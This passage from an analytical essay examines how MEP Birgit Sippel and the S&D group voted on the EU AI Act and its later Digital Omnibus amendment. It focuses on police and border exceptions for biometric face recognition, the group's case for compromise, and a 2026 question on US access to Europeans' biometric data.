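Sippel returned to biometric data and borders on 20 March 2026, when she signed a parliamentary question to the Commission. The European Parliament lists 49 signatories, led by Leila Chaibi of the Left group. Fifteen belong to the S&D, and Marquardt also signed.

The United States wanted access to Europeans' biometric data, including fingerprints, by December 2026. It threatened otherwise to end visa-free travel for citizens of the Schengen area, according to a question to the Commission by Chaibi, Kennes and colleagues (2026), *Trasferimento dei dati biometrici dei cittadini europei all'amministrazione Trump*. In the Italian version, they called this ultimatum an unacceptable violation of Europeans' sovereignty and privacy. They asked whether the American position complied with EU data protection law, and which red lines would make the Commission suspend the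 talks indefinitely. They also asked whether all American agencies, including the National Security Agency, would receive the data, how the Commission would support a member state that refused to negotiate, and whether the EU would respond in kind if the Americans ended visa-free travel.

The governments were also concerned about the scale of the transfers. Statewatch's *US access to EU citizens biometric data* quoted a note that called for a clear limit on the purposes of the exchange and for safeguards "to avoid a mass transfer of data". Chaibi and colleagues cited the EU's data protection supervisor, who had said the agreement would be the EU's first on large-scale transfers of Europeans' biometric data to a non-EU country, and had asked for a thorough assessment of its effects on fundamental rights.

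The question suggests that Sippel still opposed the large-scale use of biometric data by security authorities more than two years after the deal. It is weak evidence of her view of the deal, since the question does not mention the AI Act and had 49 signatories. It also concerns Europeans' data in American hands, whereas the databases she criticised in 2022 mostly affect foreigners in Europe.

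## Why the S&D voted for the Act, and how Sippel stood

Sippel voted for the AI Act on 13 March 2024, despite its exceptions for police, intelligence services and border authorities. Every other S&D member who took part also voted for it, except one who abstained. The group's speakers presented the law as a clear gain for citizens and workers, and Petar Vitanov, speaking for the group, blamed the governments for whatever was missing.

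### A compromise at risk

In January 2024 it was still uncertain whether the December deal would become law. Svenja Hahn, the German liberal who had doubted in 2022 that a ban would survive, was following the law through the negotiations for her group as a shadow rapporteur. Table.Media reported on 12 January that her party, the FDP, opposed the rules on biometric recognition in public spaces. Hahn called it "unspeakable" that Spain, which had led the talks for the Council, had let the written text differ on crucial points from what had been agreed.

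Some governments wanted to reopen the deal for the opposite reason. France and Germany, among others, argued for looser rules on the most powerful AI models, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*. The member states' ambassadors still approved the text on 2 February, with few last-minute changes. A week earlier, the KI Bundesverband (2024), an association of German AI companies, had warned that rejecting the Act could create even more uncertainty. It also thought that surveillance of public spaces was mainly a matter of security policy and belonged in a separate debate.

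Parliament's two lead committees approved the agreement on 13 February by 71 votes to 8, with 7 abstentions (Clark, 2024, *EU’s AI Act passes crucial parliament vote*). These totals do not show how Sippel voted. Brando Benifei, the S&D's lead negotiator, said it was time to move on to implementation (Baccini, 2024, *A new decisive step for the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*).

The full Parliament followed a month later, by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. With this vote the European Parliament (2024) formally replaced its position of June 2023, including the complete ban on live identification. Members who had all supported that ban in committee now went different ways, as the European Parliament's roll-call lists show:

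| Member | Group | Parliament's version, May 2023 | Final Act, March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birgit Sippel | S&D | For | For |
| Brando Benifei | S&D | For | For |
| Erik Marquardt | Greens | For | For |
| Svenja Hahn | Renew | For | Abstained |
| Patrick Breyer | Greens | For | Against |

Four other FDP members abstained with Hahn, whose complaints went beyond surveillance. In the debate the day before the vote, she also warned of red tape that large technology companies would cope with more easily than small firms. She was fairly positive about the outcome on civil rights, saying that Parliament had failed to get the governments to accept a ban on live surveillance but had secured important legal hurdles to its use.

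### What Sippel's vote can tell us

Sippel did not explain her vote in that debate. The European Parliament's *Verbatim report of proceedings* (2024) contains no speech or written statement by her, although several of her S&D colleagues submitted written statements. Members could correct their votes in the two weeks after the session, but she did not.

Another vote that day makes party discipline a less convincing explanation for Sippel's vote. Just before the AI Act, members voted on the European Media Freedom Act, which protects journalists and their sources from state interference. Most of the S&D supported it, but Sippel and three other German Social Democrats abstained. All four then voted for the AI Act. So she was willing to break with her group when she disagreed with a law.

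The comparison is limited because abstaining on the AI Act would have been a much bigger step. Her committee had jointly led on the AI Act but had not led on the media law, and the S&D's own rapporteur had negotiated the AI Act deal. As coordinator, she was also responsible for organising her colleagues' votes in that committee.

Her vote is even weaker evidence of her view of the police exceptions alone. Members voted once, on the whole agreement, so they could not support the new bans while rejecting the exceptions. A member who found the rules on face recognition unacceptable could still decide that the rest of the law justified voting for it.

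### The S&D's case for the law

Benifei opened the debate by listing what Parliament had won. The Act would ban emotion recognition at work and in education, and software that infers people's ethnicity, religion or political views from biometric data. He said no algorithm would be allowed to predict whether a particular person would commit a crime, because this violates the presumption of innocence. In 2022, Sippel had put her name to a ban on predictive policing for the same reason.

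He overstated the scope of that last ban. Article 5(1)(d) forbids such predictions only when they rest solely on profiling or on an assessment of someone's personality. Police may still use software that combines a profile with other evidence, or that predicts where crimes will happen, so the Act only partly met her demand.

Much of the S&D's case for the Act concerned discrimination, patient safety and workers' rights rather than policing. Benifei spoke of software that discriminates against women or people who are not white when it selects job applicants, and of systems that put patients at risk. Developers of such high-risk systems would have to check their data, make the systems secure and allow for human control. Employers would have to tell workers when they used AI. Christel Schaldemose, a Danish S&D member, said that AI must never decide who gets hired or fired. These are central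 concerns for a social democratic party, and rejecting the Act over its police exceptions would also have meant rejecting these protections.

Benifei did not mention police use of face recognition in either of his two speeches. Vitanov did, briefly. He said Parliament had "introduced stricter safeguards" on remote biometric identification, and that any shortcomings were not due to a lack of fight on its part. He said the Council was the one "who is in debt with its citizens". He then gave the rest of his speaking time to Hahn.

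Juan Fernando López Aguilar, a Spanish S&D member, counted "indiscriminate" biometric recognition among the uses the Act prohibits. Parliament had set out to ban live identification by police altogether, but the Act's defenders now claimed only to have banned its indiscriminate use. That is a real limit, but it doesn't resolve Sippel's 2022 objection.

Ibán García Del Blanco, also from Spain, argued that democratic lawmaking has to bring together many different wills and ideologies. Carlos Zorrinho of Portugal warned in writing that the law was designed for an open and democratic society and would quickly be crushed and manipulated without one. Clara Ponsatí, an independent Catalan member, shared this worry but reached the opposite conclusion. She recalled that Spain had spied on Catalans with Pegasus, which she considered a much weaker technology, and asked how anyone could believe that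 governments had requested the exceptions in good faith.

The SPD-Bundestagsfraktion, the party's group in the German parliament, made the case for compromise most directly. It said it had argued early on for far-reaching bans on biometric surveillance, but that Germany and Europe needed the Act to protect people from discrimination, broad surveillance and manipulation, and to give companies legal certainty. It thought throwing away the good results of several years of negotiation would be "fatal", meaning disastrous. There is no evidence of whether Sippel shared these views.

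### Would police have been freer without the Act?

The EU already had a law on how police handle biometric data, the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016. Article 10 allows police to use such data to identify someone only when strictly necessary and with safeguards for the person's rights. Police also need one of three grounds: a law permits it, it protects someone's vital interests, or the person has obviously made the data public.

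The AI Act is stricter on live identification. According to its recital 38, police can no longer rely on those three grounds alone and must stay within the exceptions of Article 5. For example, if a missing child's life were in danger in a country with no law on live identification, police could have argued under the directive that a live search protected the child's vital interests, but the Act forbids that search. According to the same recital, the Act is not meant to give police a legal basis for processing personal data.

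For searches of recorded footage, the directive still applies and the Act adds weak conditions of its own. Member states may also pass stricter rules for these searches. Rejecting the Act would therefore have left police with fewer legal restrictions.

The critics' best answer is political. Breyer told Parliament that instead of protecting people from a high-tech surveillance state, the Act regulates in meticulous detail how to introduce one. Sandra Pereira, a Portuguese member of the Left group, said its long list of exceptions legitimised the practices. In an open letter to the Bundestag on the day of the vote, campaigners said the exceptions invited governments across Europe to expand public surveillance (AlgorithmWatch, *Menschenrechte schützen*, 2024).

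This is plausible, since governments can now point to Article 5 as a model. Hesse's introduction of live cameras in 2025 fits this account but doesn't prove it, because Hesse might have introduced them anyway.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green who supported the Act, called it "much better, than no regulation at all", though he admitted that it was weaker than Parliament had wished and that he would have loved a complete ban on face recognition. Kateřina Konečná, a Czech member of the Left group, disagreed. She said the EU had been too eager to be first in the world, and that it would be better to come second than to signal that spying on citizens was acceptable.

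Some of the Act's critics nevertheless treated it as a minimum on which national parliaments could build. In *EU Parliament votes on AI Act*, Vieth-Ditlmann and Aszódi (2024) wrote for AlgorithmWatch that it took basic steps to protect fundamental rights but left "glaring loopholes", which member states would have to close. A week after the vote, in *Anonymität erhalten*, Domscheit-Berg, Sitte and other Left party members of the Bundestag (2024) called the Act an urgently needed legal basis for the use of AI, but said it also prepared the way for more mass surveillance. They proposed that Germany ban face recognition in public.

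This supports the S&D's argument that a state could still go further. But the right to set stricter rules matters only if a majority votes to use it. In the current Bundestag, members of the same party are still asking for such a ban, most recently Vogtschmidt, Bünger and colleagues in *Für öffentliche Räume ohne automatisierte biometrische Erkennungssysteme*.

### Could the group have held out for more?

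The fear of ending up with no law was reasonable in January, when governments were wavering, but by 13 March it was not a good reason for any individual member to vote yes. The S&D cast 129 votes in favour, according to the European Parliament's figures. If all 129 members had voted against, the Act would still have passed by 394 votes to 175. It would have passed even if the 58 Greens who supported it had also voted against.

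Sippel could therefore have abstained, as Hahn did, without endangering any of the new protections, and that would have put an objection on record. But if every member reasons that the law will pass without them, nobody takes responsibility for it, and a large group that negotiated a deal can hardly leave others to vote it through.

The group's real leverage came earlier, in the December talks, when Benifei could have refused to sign without a full ban. Breyer had reported commitments of this kind from the 2022 meeting. A refusal probably would not have worked, because the governments and much of Parliament's right wanted the exceptions. Jean-Lin Lacapelle of the far-right Identity and Democracy group welcomed that police could use AI to look for kidnap victims and investigate possible Islamist attacks. He was also pleased that the left had failed to ban software that forecasts irregular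 border crossings.

More time would not have helped either. If the talks had failed, the file would probably have passed to the Parliament elected in June 2024, in which the right was stronger. That Parliament could have resumed work on it but was less likely to insist on a ban. The S&D was therefore probably right that it could not get a better law. This justifies its vote for the Act but does not show that the rules for the police are good.

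### A second choice: the Digital Omnibus

The S&D soon had to decide whether to accept changes to the AI Act, which it had voted for. In November 2025 the Commission was about to propose them in the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. Sippel and five S&D colleagues, including Benifei, wrote to the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, who had defended exceptions for the police as an EPP member in 2023. Agence Europe's *Social Democrats in European Parliament up in arms* reported that the six were responding to a leaked draft.

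In the S&D Group's letter, *Safeguarding Europe’s Regulatory Leadership in the Upcoming Digital Omnibus* (2025), the six firmly opposed "any delay" to the AI Act. They rejected changes to its definitions and its list of high-risk uses, and worried that the Commission would weaken the duty to register systems. They would not accept the removal of Article 27, which requires an assessment of effects on fundamental rights. They wrote that the EU should finish the technical standards that companies needed for compliance, rather than reopen the law.

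Sippel signed the letter as LIBE coordinator. It is the clearest sign that she came to see the Act as worth defending, since the signatories wrote that a delay would expose citizens to harms that the Act "proportionally addresses". They also listed biometric systems among the tools of commercial and state surveillance that erode privacy and even the freedom to demonstrate. But the letter was a joint text and did not mention the police exceptions, so the phrase about proportionality does not show what she thought of those exceptions.

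The amendment, in force since July 2026, still delayed the start of the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including police and border tools, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, it moved the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Before the vote scheduled for 16 June 2026, Sippel published a newsletter setting out the position of the "Europa-SPD", the party's members in the European Parliament. They criticised the amendment for going beyond simplification. They argued that it gave large parts of industry special treatment and would partly exempt manufacturers covered by the EU's machinery rules from the AI Act. They feared more complexity and weaker consumer protection. They welcomed a ban on "nudifier" apps, which use AI to undress or sexualise people in pictures, as an important tool against digital violence. The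 ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

On balance, the SPD's members supported the compromise, citing the Act's importance to the economy and society and the need for the revised rules to take effect quickly. The newsletter item contains nothing about the postponement that the November letter had opposed or about biometric surveillance. It gives the delegation's position but does not record how Sippel herself voted.

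The argument for compromise was weaker in 2026 than in 2024. Rejecting the deal in 2024 would have meant having no AI Act, at least for a while. By the 2026 vote the Act was already law, and without the amendment its duties for high-risk systems would have started on schedule less than seven weeks later. For someone worried about police and border authorities, starting on schedule would have been better than the delay. The case for the amendment depended on the nudifier ban and on sparing companies from duties for which the standards were not ready.

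In the same newsletter, the SPD's members announced that they would vote against another negotiated text that week, the new EU regulation on deportations, because it allowed deportation centres outside the EU without a binding legal framework.
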